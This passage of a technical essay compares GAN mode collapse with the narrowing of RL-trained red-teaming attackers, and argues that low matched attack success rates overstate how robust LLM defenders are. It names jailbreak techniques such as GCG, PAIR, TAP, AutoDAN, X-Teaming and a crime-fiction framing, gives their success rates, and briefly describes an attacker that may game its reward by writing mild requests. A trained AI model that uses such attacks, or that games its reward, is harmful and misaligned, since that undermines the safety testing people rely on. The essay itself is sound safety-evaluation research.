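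For pairs of samples, the two generators' distances from the real data differ. At least one of two real samples falls below 0.2 with probability $1-0.8^2=0.36$, which never happens with the first generator, so its distance rises to 0.36. The second generator puts both samples in the upper half with probability $0.7^2=0.49$, against 0.25 for real data, so its distance is only 0.24. The generator that dropped a region now has the higher loss. Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which generators with strong mode collapse have losses toward the upper end of the possible range when the discriminator classifies groups of samples.

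On stacked MNIST, a standard GAN covered 79 of the 1,000 digit combinations. When the discriminator judged samples in pairs, the GAN covered all 1,000 in each of ten runs. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, judging samples in groups of two to four raised coverage less, from 79 to between 485 and 667.

### What a limited discriminator can miss

Better training can't remove every cause of collapse. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proved that a discriminator with limited capacity may be unable to detect a lack of diversity. Suppose the discriminator has $p$ parameters, and the generator outputs only a fixed list of $m$ images drawn from the real data. If $m$ is at least about $p/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms, then with high probability no discriminator of that size can separate the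 list from the full distribution by more than $\varepsilon$, however much real data it is trained on. This is because there are only so many meaningfully different discriminators of a given size, and a long enough list gives nearly the right average for all of them at once.

The theorem proves that the loophole exists, but not that it is large in practice. Lin and colleagues' standard discriminator for stacked MNIST had $p=4.3$ million parameters. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 430 million images, and a generator that could produce that many different images would be very diverse by any ordinary standard.

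Arora and colleagues also proved that a mixture of roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ generators, again ignoring constants and logarithms, can reach an approximate equilibrium with the discriminator. At this equilibrium, the discriminator answers ½ everywhere, which is no better than guessing, and neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its strategy. This result does not rule out mode collapse, because the proof needs only generators that can each produce something close to a single image. The equilibrium can therefore exist even when the mixture produces only a finite list of outputs.

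Their practical version, MIX+GAN, trains up to about five generators and five discriminators, with learned weights that determine how often each one is used. Some of the weights shrank toward zero during training, so the mixture itself was collapsing, and the researchers added an entropy term to keep the weights more even. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five had an Inception Score of 7.72, compared with 7.16 for a single GAN and 7.34 for a single GAN about five times as large. (The score rises when each image clearly belongs to one class and the images together cover many classes.)

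*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a generator's output can be far from the real distribution even though no polynomial-size discriminator in a broad class can detect the difference. The paper's generators work on the same principle as pseudorandom numbers, which come from a short seed but pass every efficient test of randomness.

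### Counting outputs with the birthday paradox

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether real GANs have this problem. Nobody can list all the images a generator might produce, but duplicates in a random sample reveal roughly how many there are, just as a room of 23 people has an even chance of containing a shared birthday. If a generator produces $N$ images with equal probability, a sample of $M$ images contains a duplicate with probability

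$$\gamma\approx 1-e^{-M^2/2N},\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\approx\frac{M^2}{2\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

Their procedure uses a program to find the 20 most similar pairs in a batch of generated images, has people check those pairs for duplicates, and repeats this with new batches.

A standard GAN trained on CelebA, which contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, produced a duplicate in at least half of the batches of about 400. The formula gives $N\approx 160{,}000/1.39\approx 115{,}000$. Arora and Zhang use the simpler upper figure of $M^2$, or 160,000, which is still smaller than the training set. The duplicated faces weren't copies of training images, so the generator had not just memorized its data. ALI, another type of GAN, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, so its $N$ is between about 700,000 and a million.

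They also tested a mixture of three GANs built with Arora and colleagues' method, and it produced duplicates at the same batch size as the single GAN. The better Inception Score came from a mixture of five GANs and different images, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that a mixture can improve a quality score without producing a wider range of outputs.

$N$ is only an effective number. A generator that produced one image 10% of the time and spread the rest over billions would repeat that image in about 61% of batches of 20. In general, the test estimates $1/\sum_x p(x)^2$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of output $x$. The same formula converts the concentration of an attacker's output into an effective number of equally common families.

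Arora and Zhang also found that diversity grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before leveling off, as the theory suggests. They call this a crude first test. Lin and colleagues, however, varied the size of their networks tenfold on the 25-cluster grid and saw little effect on coverage.

### Recent theory

GANs are no longer the usual choice for generating images, as the lecture notes *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) point out, so most of these experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Adversarial losses are still used as components of other systems, such as *GAS* (2025), which helps diffusion models produce images in fewer steps. Mode collapse also persists, and *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) calls it the central concern with adversarial training.

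*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains mode collapse geometrically. A discriminator that judges samples in isolation may separate real from generated data with a single boundary, and the generator can then succeed by moving all its samples just past that boundary, even to one place. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (2020) had shown that the standard loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind. Huang and colleagues use a relativistic loss, which scores each generated sample relative to a real one. In effect, this creates a boundary around every real example, so the generator can't leave any of them out.

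With the same two penalties on the discriminator's gradients, the relativistic loss covered all 1,000 combinations on stacked MNIST, while the standard loss covered 693. Huang and colleagues also proved that training converges if it starts close enough to the solution. That guarantee is weak in practice, because it also holds for a version with only one of the penalties, which diverged early in training.

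Mode collapse can occur without an adversary. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) reports it in continuous normalizing flows, which gradually transform noise into data without a discriminator. Two modes merge into one when the rank of the model's weights is too low to carry each mode to its own target.

### Where attackers differ from generators

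Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their attacker and defender to a generator and discriminator, because the same score enters the two objectives with opposite signs. The comparison works well for the mechanism of collapse. Their attacker trains against a frozen defender for a number of steps, and the reward scores each attack separately, so the attacker gains by concentrating on whatever works best at the moment. When the defender has learned to refuse it, the attacker gains by moving on. (Whether this chase ever settles is a question about games in general.)

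The largest difference is that a GAN's generator has real data to match and an attacker does not. A perfect generator would cover every mode of that data, so each missed mode is an error under the GAN objective. If an attacker's only goal is to succeed against the current defender, concentrating on the best attack is the correct solution rather than a failure of training.

Researchers can supply a target themselves. Yu and colleagues reward their attacker for moving toward an even spread over their 120 strategy cells, and *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains an attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Because researchers choose these targets, they don't necessarily reflect the attacks a model will face. For example, an even spread gives as much weight to a strategy that never works as to one that always does. Having a target also doesn't guarantee coverage.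 *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that attackers trained to match a reward-based distribution still settled on prompts from a single category of harm.

The lack of real data also weakens the remedies. Minibatch discrimination and PacGAN both show the discriminator groups of real samples, from which it learns how much similarity is normal, and the relativistic loss needs a real example for every generated one. A developer can penalize an attacker for writing similar attacks, but has no real samples to show how much similarity is too much. The penalty also has to go into the attacker's reward. In a GAN it can come from the discriminator, but a defender should refuse a harmful prompt whether or not it resembles the others in the batch.

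Unrolling needs no real data beyond what the discriminator already uses. Its logic also applies to attackers, since an attack would receive less reward if the defender could easily learn to refuse it. But each attacker update would require simulating several defender updates, and this would take a lot of compute with Bullwinkel and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter defender.

GAN training and adversarial training also differ in which model the developer keeps. A GAN developer usually keeps the generator and discards the discriminator, so mode collapse damages the product itself, and repeated images may reveal it. A developer who trains a defender keeps the defender and may never look closely at the attacks. Metz and colleagues note that a discriminator's estimates are accurate only in the regions where it has trained. This is tolerable in a GAN if the generator turns out well, but it leaves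 a defender vulnerable to attacks that a collapsed attacker did not produce during training.

The sign of success is also reversed, because a well-trained GAN ends with a discriminator that can only guess, while an attacker facing a well-trained defender almost always fails. An attacker that has collapsed onto exploits the defender already resists also almost always fails, so the two cases look the same.

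A larger discriminator made Arora and Zhang's GAN generators diversify, but Bullwinkel and colleagues' results count against expecting a stronger opponent to do the same for an attacker. Their attackers trained against a relatively strong defender, GPT-4.1, produced attacks that worked better and transferred better to other models, yet these attackers almost always used the crime-fiction framing.

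Another approach is to train each side against older versions of its opponent, so that neither can exploit the latest version of the other. Metz and colleagues tried this on the ring, scoring the generator against five discriminators saved at different times. Training became less stable as the saves were spaced further apart, and they suspect that the generator exploited regions where the old discriminators were inaccurate. Training against old attackers may still help a defender remember how to refuse their attacks, but this experiment doesn't support using old defenders to keep an attacker's attacks varied.

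The methods for detecting collapse transfer better than the methods for preventing it. The birthday test needs only a sample of attacks and a way to recognize two that use the same strategy. Metz and colleagues searched for the closest match to a real photograph, and a developer could similarly take an attack known to work and measure how likely the attacker is to write something like it. GAN researchers had built datasets with 8, 25 or 1,000 modes, so they could count exactly how many were missing. A developer could similarly plant a known set of weaknesses in a defender and count how many the attacker finds, though an attacker that finds them all might still miss natural ones.

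GAN research also distinguishes missing modes from reduced variety within the remaining modes. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) notes that the two problems respond to different remedies. Tava's data include an example of reduced variety within modes, the run in which attacks spread more evenly across the families but became more alike within each one.

The chase around the ring can't fully explain mode collapse in attackers. In the follow-up to Tava's experiment, the attacker lost about as much diversity against a defender that never trained as against one that did, so even a fixed opponent is enough to reward concentrating on a narrow range of attacks.

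## Why attackers trained by reinforcement learning narrow

If an attacker narrows even against a fixed defender, the cause is probably how the attacker trains. Two framings and some arithmetic show how training could narrow it.

### Small advantages compound

Suppose an attacker divides its output evenly between two framings, one of which succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. Suppose also that each update multiplies a framing's probability by the exponential of its success rate, then rescales both probabilities so that they sum to one. The odds of the better framing over the other grow by a factor of $e^{0.6-0.5}=e^{0.1}\approx 1.105$ per update, so after $n$ updates

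$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=e^{0.1n}.$$

After 24 updates, the number in each of Tava's runs, the odds favor the stronger framing by about 11 to 1, so the attacker uses it 92% of the time and the weaker framing 8%. After 48 updates, the odds are 121 to 1. The attacker then hardly ever uses the weaker framing, even though it still beats the defender half the time.

The constant factor is an idealization. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze gradient ascent on a policy's logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. They find that

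$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

where the advantage $a_i$ is the reward of option $i$ minus the policy's current average reward. For the two framings, the right side equals $0.2\,p_1p_2$, which starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the shares diverge. At that pace, 24 units of training time produce shares of about 75% and 25%, and reaching 92% and 8% takes about 79 units. The update rule changes the speed of the narrowing but not its direction.

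Because the current shares appear in this equation, an option can gain share just by being common. If two framings succeed equally often and both beat a third, the more common of the two grows faster while the third declines. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one option is unavoidable even among equally good ones. Their equation doesn't fully support this conclusion, because once the worse option is gone, the remaining advantages are zero and the shares stop changing. Real training is noisier, though, and in their test on a grid with four equally rewarding regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus meant to encourage exploration.

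### How GRPO weights attacks

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) introduced GRPO to improve a model's mathematical reasoning while using less memory than an earlier algorithm. GRPO weights each attack by its group-relative advantage, which measures it against the rest of the group. When the rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a share $s$ of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{s/(1-s)}$. In a group of 16 attacks with one success, the success gets +3.9 and each failure −0.26. With 15 successes, each success gets +0.26 and the one failure −3.9.

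Early in training, when successes are rare, a few lucky attacks can dominate the update. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the follow-up to Tava's experiment, reanalyzed the three original runs and found that groups with exactly one success supplied 45% to 66% of all positive advantage in the first three updates. Diversity was still falling in the last three updates, when these groups supplied only 2% to 8%. Lucky early successes therefore can't fully explain the narrowing, although their influence may have lasted.

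Late in training, the advantages mostly penalize attacks that lack the common opening. Suppose 85% of a group's attacks share an opening and succeed 62% of the time, while the rest succeed 52% of the time, which is close to what happened late in the follow-up's co-trained arm. The group's average is 60.5%, so attacks with the common opening have an average advantage of +0.03 and the others −0.17. The recorded advantages were similar: near zero for the common opening from the 17th update onward, and between −0.12 and −0.18 for the others over updates 17 to 21. Training thus discouraged attacks that still worked about half the time because they worked slightly less often than those with the common opening.

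The advantage calculation doesn't compare the content of the attacks. If all 16 attacks are near-copies of each other and all succeed, every advantage is zero, and only the KL penalty could restore variety.

### What the KL penalty preserves

The KL penalty has an exact effect if training reaches the best possible policy. For one harmful request, the attacker maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

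over all distributions $\pi$ whose probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, gives

$$R(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

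The odds between two texts are therefore their original odds times $e^{(R_1-R_2)/\beta}$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. If the texts start out equally likely and earn rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the final odds are $e^1\approx 2.7$ to 1 at a $\beta$ of 0.1, the value Bullwinkel and colleagues used. At Tava's $\beta$ of 0.005, they are $e^{20}$ to 1, or about 485 million to 1.

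*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that KL and entropy penalties prevent mode collapse because they keep the probability of every action above zero. They do keep it above zero, but that helps little when the odds are 485 million to 1. The weaker framing would almost certainly never have appeared among the 36,864 training attacks that one of Tava's runs produced.

These odds are also idealized. They assume an exact KL penalty and assume that every text using a framing has the same chance of success. Changing either assumption changes the answer enormously:

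| Assumption | Odds at β = 0.1 | Odds at β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Same success probability for every text in a framing, exact KL penalty | 2.7 to 1 | 485 million to 1 |
| Same success probability for every text in a framing, GRPO's penalty and advantages | about 4 to 1 | about 80 to 1 |
| Each text always works or always fails | 1.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

The GRPO figures follow from an equation in Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*. They show that GRPO's penalty has a different gradient from the exact KL divergence. With large groups, training settles where

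$$\pi(y)\Big(1-\frac{R(y)-\bar R}{\beta\sigma}\Big)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y),$$

with $\bar R$ as the average reward and $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.5 in this example. Because $\sigma$ multiplies $\beta$, the penalty weakens as rewards become more uniform. At a success rate of 95%, $\sigma$ is only 0.22, so the penalty loosens as the attacker improves.

The 1.2 to 1 odds are the most relevant to Tava's experiments. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers texts that either succeed or fail. All successful texts then have the same reward, so the optimal policy leaves the odds between them unchanged. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this policy becomes the starting model with its failures removed. If 60% of the texts in one framing work and 50% in the other, the final shares are about 55% and 45%. Tava's defender always chose the most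 probable next token (temperature zero), so a given attack on a given version of it should nearly always have had the same result. The exact optimum therefore can't explain most of the narrowing, even with a $\beta$ of 0.005.

Dymetman's explanation is that real models often can't represent this optimum. A language model can easily concentrate on one successful text, but matching the original proportions of all successful texts requires coordinating its choices at every token. If $\beta$ is small, a slightly higher success rate outweighs any loss of variety. Dymetman tested this with a policy that writes three digits from 0 to 2 and succeeds when the first and last match. The policy chose the last digit based only on the middle one, so it could not represent the optimum. At a $\beta$ of 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on three of the nine successful sequences, whereas removing the failures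 from the starting model would have left 49% on the other six. At 0.1, it put 97% on a single sequence. A more capable policy that could represent the optimum also collapsed at small $\beta$, which Dymetman attributes to the strong pull toward success early in training. That the same happens in a language model with billions of parameters is an unproven prediction.

Even a perfectly trained attacker would inherit the starting model's tendencies. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that if two outputs have equal rewards, lowering $\beta$ does not raise the probability of the rarer one. An exploit family that the starting model writes once in 10,000 attempts would stay rare relative to equally effective ones. Penalizing the forward KL divergence, which averages over the starting model's texts instead of the attacker's, does not reliably fix this. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this penalty can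 also favor concentrated policies, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) finds it vulnerable to large rewards.

### An early test of the penalty

In 2022, Perez and colleagues found the questions about being invisible in an experiment that varied the strength of this penalty. They first trained the attacker to imitate questions that had already drawn offensive replies, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a weight of $\alpha$ on the KL penalty and $1-\alpha$ on the reinforcement-learning loss. They tried $\alpha$ values of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. In the notation used above, $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which gives 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43.

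With the penalty at its strongest setting, the attacker's questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human adversaries. At the weakest setting, which was only about a third lower, more than three quarters of the attacker's questions contained the same word.

The reward, $-\log(1-q)$, probably made this change larger. Here $q$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply was offensive. The reward has no upper limit, and raising $q$ from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.3 to it. At the exact optimum, that increase would multiply a question's odds by about 30 with the strongest penalty and by more than 200 with the weakest.

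The untrained model had already written a successful question about becoming invisible, so reinforcement learning amplified an existing pattern. Perez and colleagues varied the penalty's strength directly, so their results are good evidence that it matters, though they used an older learning algorithm and a chatbot that did not train in response to the attacks.

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) instead removed the attacker's usual reward for writing varied prompts. The attacker then collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts in both experiments, one on eliciting toxic text from GPT-2-xl and the other on eliciting false statements from a version of GPT-3.

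### A reproduction in three runs

Tava tested whether the narrowing that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw with AdvGRPO, their co-training method, would recur with other models. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, the defender was the smaller Phi-4-mini, and the attacker's only reward was for success. Tava's precautions against unstable training included limiting the number of attacks per update and raising the learning rate gradually.

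ADR, which measures the spread of attacks relative to the untrained attacker, had fallen to just over 0.6 in all three runs by the final check. Earlier in training, none of the six checks after the fourth and eighth rounds had met Tava's criterion for a loss of diversity. ADR fell as first attempts succeeded more often, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.91. But both also changed steadily with the number of updates, so the correlations don't establish that one caused the other.

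Requests for the content in another format supplied most of the untrained attackers' successes but only 16% of successes in the last three updates, while hypothetical framing rose from none to 63%. If training had only amplified whatever was common at first, the share of format requests would have grown, so differences in success rates, or changes in the defender, must also have mattered.

Tava stopped after seeing diversity fall below the threshold in all three runs, so the confidence intervals somewhat understate the uncertainty. The defender also trained in every run, so the experiment could not separate the defender's influence from the attacker's own tendency to narrow.

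### Six candidate mechanisms

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* addresses this with three arms that start from the same models and random seed. In one, attacker and defender train together as before. In another the defender never trains, and in the last the attacker's learning rate is half as large. The success rates below are against the untrained defender in every arm:

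| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attacks that succeed after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that succeed after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The study compares these arms and the three earlier runs with what each of six mechanisms would predict:

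| Mechanism | Prediction if it were the main cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The defender's adaptation | Less narrowing against a frozen defender | The frozen arm narrowed sooner and about as far |
| A success edge, meaning that some attacks work more often regardless of training | Attacks that resemble earlier successes succeed more often | They did in every arm, by 10 to 15 percentage points |
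| Reinforcement by the reward | Successful attacks vary less than attacks in general, and updates make them more common | They varied less in 72 of 72 earlier updates, but the effect of updates on their probability is unknown |
| The cap of 512 attacks per update | The selected attacks are less varied than the rest | Their diversity was almost the same |
| Unusually large updates | No narrowing when all updates are small | The arm with half the learning rate had only small updates and lost 30% of its diversity |
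| The diversity measure | No narrowing after correction for length | Length explained part of the fall |

The study's preferred explanation is that some attacks work slightly better, so the reward gives them positive advantages and the next batch contains more of them. A comparison across batches supports the first step. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same request in the previous batch. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was more likely to succeed too, and this was equally true with a frozen defender.

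The narrowness of the successful attacks supports the later steps, though less directly. In the first three updates of the three earlier runs, the mean distance between successes was 0.73 to 0.87 times the mean distance between all valid attacks. If training had removed the failures only once, ADR might have ended near that range. It ended at 0.60 to 0.64, which suggests that the selection compounded over several updates. The comparison is rough because early successes were few and came from a minority of the requests.

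Some of the results fit this explanation less well. If reinforcement works as proposed, an attack family that is overrepresented among the successes should become more common in the next batch. The correlation between overrepresentation and growth in the next batch was close to zero in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01) and higher in the new arms (0.65, 0.49 and 0.30). The family labels may be too broad to capture what training reinforced. Measuring the probability of the same attacks before and after an update would have tested the link directly, but no one did this.

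The study also never changed the reward, so it can't show that a different reward would have kept the attacks varied. It used a single classifier to judge success, and the advantage in success may partly come from bias in that classifier. If so, the attacker was converging on the classifier's mistakes as well as the defender's weaknesses. The study also measured diversity with a single encoder, and a second one might give a different estimate of how much strategic variety the attacker lost.

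### Whether a moving defender prevents narrowing

Tava concludes that training the defender delayed narrowing by about six updates but did not prevent it. The second point is fairly clear in this setting, because all four runs that used the full learning rate and trained the defender lost more than a third of their diversity.

The delay is less certain. Each arm ran only once, and the co-trained and frozen arms' ADRs were already 0.16 apart after the first two updates, when their configurations were still identical and the defender had not yet trained. The frozen arm's attacker also moved extremely far from its starting model in both of those updates, which may have made it narrow sooner. The six-update delay comes from comparing the frozen arm, which crossed 0.75 at the 10th update, with one co-trained run, which crossed it at the 16th. The three earlier co-trained runs crossed it at the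 12th, 10th and 11th. The frozen arm fell further, to 0.50 after 12 updates, when the earlier runs were between 0.70 and 0.76. A defender that is also training may therefore well slow the narrowing, but six updates is probably too high an estimate of the usual delay.

The defender was also a weak opponent. It trained for only about 12 optimizer steps after every two attacker updates. From the eighth round on, it fitted its training examples almost perfectly but did little to stop new attacks. Over the last four updates, 57% to 65% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 51% to 67% against the frozen defender. Tava's experiment therefore provides little evidence about a defender that learns to block whole families of attacks. The study cites Self-RedTeam, a self-play method whose developers report diverse attacks, as a possible counterexample.

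Even a stronger defender may not keep the attacker varied. In the example with two framings, suppose that after 24 updates the defender learns to block the dominant one completely. The other framing now has an advantage of 0.5 instead of a disadvantage of 0.1, so the odds return to even after about five updates and reach 11 to 1 in its favor after five more. The attacker has switched framings but is as narrow as before. To keep both in use, the defender would have to respond while the odds were still close to even, and keep the two success rates nearly equal from then on.

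## Why a failed attacker does not show a robust defense

Right after the defender in that example blocks the dominant framing, the attacker succeeds only 4% of the time. It still uses the blocked framing for 92% of its attacks, and the other framing, which it uses for the remaining 8%, works half the time. A developer who measured the success rate then would report 4%, even though an attacker that used only the other framing would succeed half the time. If the attacker had relied even more on the dominant framing before the patch, the reported rate would be lower and would take longer to rise again.

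To conclude from such a figure that the defender is robust, the developer has to assume that:

1. the attacker searched the threat space, meaning everything the threat model allows;
2. no attack exists if that search fails;
3. the patch generalizes beyond the exploits that the attacker found.

A complete search would make the last assumption unnecessary. Real searches are incomplete, so developers rely on generalization to cover whatever the attacker missed.

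Narrowing creates false confidence only if the defender learns to stop the exploits the attacker uses most, and the attacker doesn't switch to others before the developer measures robustness. Tava's attackers narrowed in all three runs, but their median success rate in training rose from 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three, so the defender did not look robust.

### An example with five families

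Suppose five exploit families work against a defender, and the attacker has settled on family A because it works best. The developer trains the defender until family A's success rate falls to 2%. The training also cuts the success rate of each of the other four families, but only by a tenth.

| | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 60% | 2% |
| Families B and C | 50% each | 45% each |
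| Families D and E | 40% each | 36% each |
| Matched ASR (the attacker uses only A) | 60% | 2% |
| Average over the five families | 48% | 32.8% |
| Worst family | 60% | 45% |

The defender has improved against every family, so the developer is right that training helped, but overestimates how much. The matched ASR, the attacker's success rate against the defender it trained with, fell by 97%, while the average fell by about a third and the worst family's rate by a quarter. The robustness overestimate is 43 percentage points, the difference between 45% and 2%.

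Someone who tried one attack from each of the five families would succeed even more often. If the attempts succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is 96% before the patch and 88% after it. The patch would have to cut the success rates of B and C by 96%, instead of 10%, for 2% to be a fair description of the worst case.

### What a low success rate rules out

The matched ASR is an average of the families' success rates, weighted by how often the attacker uses each. If $p_b$ is family $b$'s share of the attacks and $q_b$ is its success rate, then

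$$\text{matched ASR}=\sum_b p_b q_b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q_b\le\frac{\text{matched ASR}}{p_b}.$$

If the matched ASR is 2%, a family that makes up half of the attacks can succeed at most 4% of the time, but one that makes up 5% could succeed up to 40% of the time. A family that makes up less than 2% could succeed every time. Running the same attacker for longer makes the 2% estimate more precise but doesn't change these limits, because each family's share stays the same.

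A low success rate is therefore good evidence about the attack families that the attacker uses often and competently. Developers go wrong when they infer from it that the defense also holds against the rest of the threat space.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect safety beyond the prompts an attacker chooses. It treats red teaming as a game in which the attacker moves first and the defender replies. At the equilibrium it aims for, the defender gives its best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker would never choose. The defender can always refuse, and a refusal always counts as safe, so its best reply is at least as safe as a refusal. Every reply at this equilibrium is therefore safe.

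The proof is valid, but like the guarantee of the min-max objective, it applies only at the solution. In practice, training corrects the defender's replies only to prompts that the attacker writes. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method only approximates the equilibrium. They observed that it became increasingly hard for their attacker to improve late in training, and they interpret this as the game reaching an equilibrium. The same pattern would appear if the attacker were stuck on a few strategies that the defender already blocks.

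### Matched rates in MAGIC and DACE

Yu and colleagues measured the gap directly by comparing MAGIC with their own method, DACE, which rewards the attacker for using neglected strategies. Each attacker rewrote the same 600 harmful requests once, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The last column of the table shows each attacker's average result across Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

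| Attacker | Success against MAGIC's defender | Success against DACE's defender | Average against four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.50% | 10.33% | 33.46% |
| MAGIC's attacker, step 300 | 3.83% | 3.67% | 14.33% |
| DACE's attacker, step 300 | 16.33% | 5.33% | 67.71% |

A developer who tested MAGIC's defender with MAGIC's attacker would have counted 23 successes in 600 attempts. A language model with no attack training succeeded 63 times, and DACE's attacker succeeded 98 times. The matched rate therefore understated the defender's weakness by at least 12.5 percentage points. Each row comes from a single training run, but these differences are much too large to result from chance in which requests were chosen.

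An untrained model found attacks that MAGIC's attacker missed, which is strong evidence against the assumption that the attacker had searched the threat space. The attacker also got worse over time. At step 150, it beat the MAGIC defender 7.67% of the time and the four other models 43.88% of the time. Its success rate against the MAGIC defender later fell to 3.83%. The table appears to use the same MAGIC defender throughout, so the drop came from a worse attacker, not a better defender.

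Matched rates can even rank defenders in the wrong order. MAGIC's defender has a lower matched rate than DACE's (3.83% versus 5.33%), but it fails more often against the most successful attacker in the table (16.33% versus 10.33%). This second comparison somewhat favors DACE, because its defender had already trained against the strongest attacker of the three.

### Narrowness or weakness

Mode collapse may not be the main reason for MAGIC's low matched rate. The two attackers' strategy entropies were almost equal, although MAGIC's attacker covered only about half as many strategy cells. A narrow attacker can also be very effective. MAGIC's attacker succeeded only 11.50% of the time against Mistral 7B, compared with 46.83% for the untrained attacker, so it had apparently lost much of its general ability to attack.

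The reward could have caused this. With Wen and colleagues' settings, the attacker gets 1.5 points for a rewritten harmful request if the defender gives a harmful reply, −0.5 if it gives a safe answer and −1.5 if it refuses (excluding a bonus for correct formatting). An attacker that rarely beats the defender can therefore raise its score by making requests so mild that the defender answers them safely. Such attacks would fail against any model. But DACE's attacker had a similar incentive and kept improving, so the reward is at most part of the explanation.

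Training for too long may also be part of the explanation. Wen and colleagues planned 300 steps but stopped at 200, and they used no KL penalty. The attacker they published was much stronger than the one Yu and colleagues tested at step 300. It beat Qwen2.5-7B 58.00% of the time, compared with 37.33% for an untrained attacker. Against its own defender, it succeeded 9.00% of the time, compared with 10.50% for the untrained attacker. That difference amounts to nine requests and could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues say the attacker lost its advantage there because the defender had trained on exactly this attacker's rewrites.

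In MAGIC, too, greater breadth did not go with greater strength. Wen and colleagues sorted their attackers' prompts into 20 categories during training. An attacker that started without practice examples concentrated on a few strategies, while one that had first imitated such examples developed a broader mixture. Yet Yu and colleagues report a higher average on the four other models for a MAGIC attacker without that practice (47.33%) than for the practiced attacker at step 300 (14.33%).

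DACE's attacker was by far the strongest against other models, but it beat its own defender about half as often as an untrained attacker did (5.33% against 10.33%). When a trained attacker does worse than an untrained one against its own defender, the cause can therefore be either mode collapse or a defender that has learned to recognize that attacker's style.

Yu and colleagues take their low matched rate of 5.33% as evidence of a stronger defense, and they are partly right, because the same attacker succeeded 86.67% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, the model their defender started from. But the untrained attacker's results show that 5.33% underestimates how often the defender fails. Rewarding the attacker for diversity made it much better at attacking other models, but it did not make the matched rate a trustworthy measure.

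### Attackers from outside the training

Both groups also tested their defenders against attackers not used in training. All but the last row below use 320 requests from HarmBench, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The multi-turn test used 158 requests with ten attack plans each, and a request counts as a success if any of its plans worked.

| Attack | How it works | Qwen2.5-7B before training | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
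|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The request as written | 25.62% | 13.44% | 12.19% |
| GCG | Uses gradients to find a string to add to the request | 43.90% | 11.25% | 10.31% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request after each reply | 44.38% | 25.31% | 17.81% |
| TAP | Explores several lines of rewriting at once | 63.75% | 35.63% | 33.43% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a population of fluent prompts | 47.81% | 24.38% | 22.18% |
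| AutoDAN-Turbo | Builds up a library of strategies | 75.00% | 54.69% | 42.81% |
| X-Teaming | Spreads the attack over several turns | 94.9% | 85.4% | 79.1% |

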